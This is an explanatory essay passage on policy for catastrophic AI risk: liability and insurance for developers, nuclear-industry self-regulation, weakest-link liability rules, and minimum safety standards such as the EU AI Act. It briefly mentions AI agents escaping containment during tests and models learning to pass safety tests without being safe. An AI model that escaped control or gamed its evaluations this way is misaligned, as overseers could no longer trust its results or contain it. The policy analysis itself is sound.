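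Governments could deter carelessness by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But a company has little reason to fear a claim far larger than everything it owns. Trout therefore examines which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much. Many start-ups couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised about four times that amount, so it could probably pay now.

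Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay isn't the main problem. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Falling behind is a more immediate threat to a start-up than a rare disaster, and many founders are overconfident.

Liability therefore works only if developers take the danger seriously and expect a court to make them pay. It can't directly deter a catastrophe that leaves no courts or survivors. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller disasters also make the largest ones less likely, which is plausible if small and large disasters have the same causes.

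He recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents, ideally from an insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. They can buy insurance from their jointly owned insurer only if they belong to the industry's safety inspectorate, and the inspectors' findings affect their premiums. The inspectorate once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the government regulator.

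Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this solution. The nuclear example shows that insurance isn't enough on its own, since operators already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The industry's self-regulation works partly because the government can take away an operator's licence.

Liability rules also affect how careful each party is. In Varian's weakest-link model, if one party must pay for every failure, the other expects full compensation and has no reason to be careful. A better rule sets a level of care and makes only those who fall below it pay. Each party then does best by meeting that level if everyone else does.

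### A minimum standard with variety above it

Governments could also enforce a minimum level of care before anything goes wrong. If a common standard limited each developer's risk to 2%, the fourth developer in the example would have to improve, and the total risk would fall from 22% to 5%. The other three might relax to 2%, since nobody would require more of them. The total would then be 8%, still much lower than the 20% that would remain if those three were perfect but the fourth didn't improve.

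Other dangerous industries already work this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the public suffers most from air crashes and nuclear accidents but relies on engineers, manufacturers and regulators to prevent them. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give companies reasons to prevent such accidents. For AI, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of the 24 risks in the survey, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions.

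No inspector can check whether a developer's risk is 2%, so a real standard would have to rely on things people can observe, such as whether agents escape during tests, how well the company protects its model weights, and what outside auditors find. It could require good results on these measures without saying how to achieve them. One developer might then rely on interpretability and another on close monitoring, as long as both kept their agents contained.

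The standard must also cover the developers most likely to be careless. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the EU's AI Act bases its duties for the most powerful general models on computing power and assessments of capability, not just on how people use the models. This helps cover a company whose product looks harmless but has dangerous abilities, though not a developer beyond the law's reach. If the fourth developer is in a country that ignores the standard, a 20% risk remains even if the other three comply perfectly, so persuading one more country to join may achieve more than making the rules stricter.

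Careful developers could share their methods to help others meet the standard. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also advances capabilities, so a careless developer might use those methods to build something more dangerous.

A common standard can also leave every developer with the same weakness. If there were a 5% chance that the required tests all miss the same fatal problem, the total risk in the example would be about 10% instead of 5%. That is still less than half the risk without a standard, and regulators could reduce it further by requiring tests from several independent groups and replacing any test that models learn to pass without being safe.
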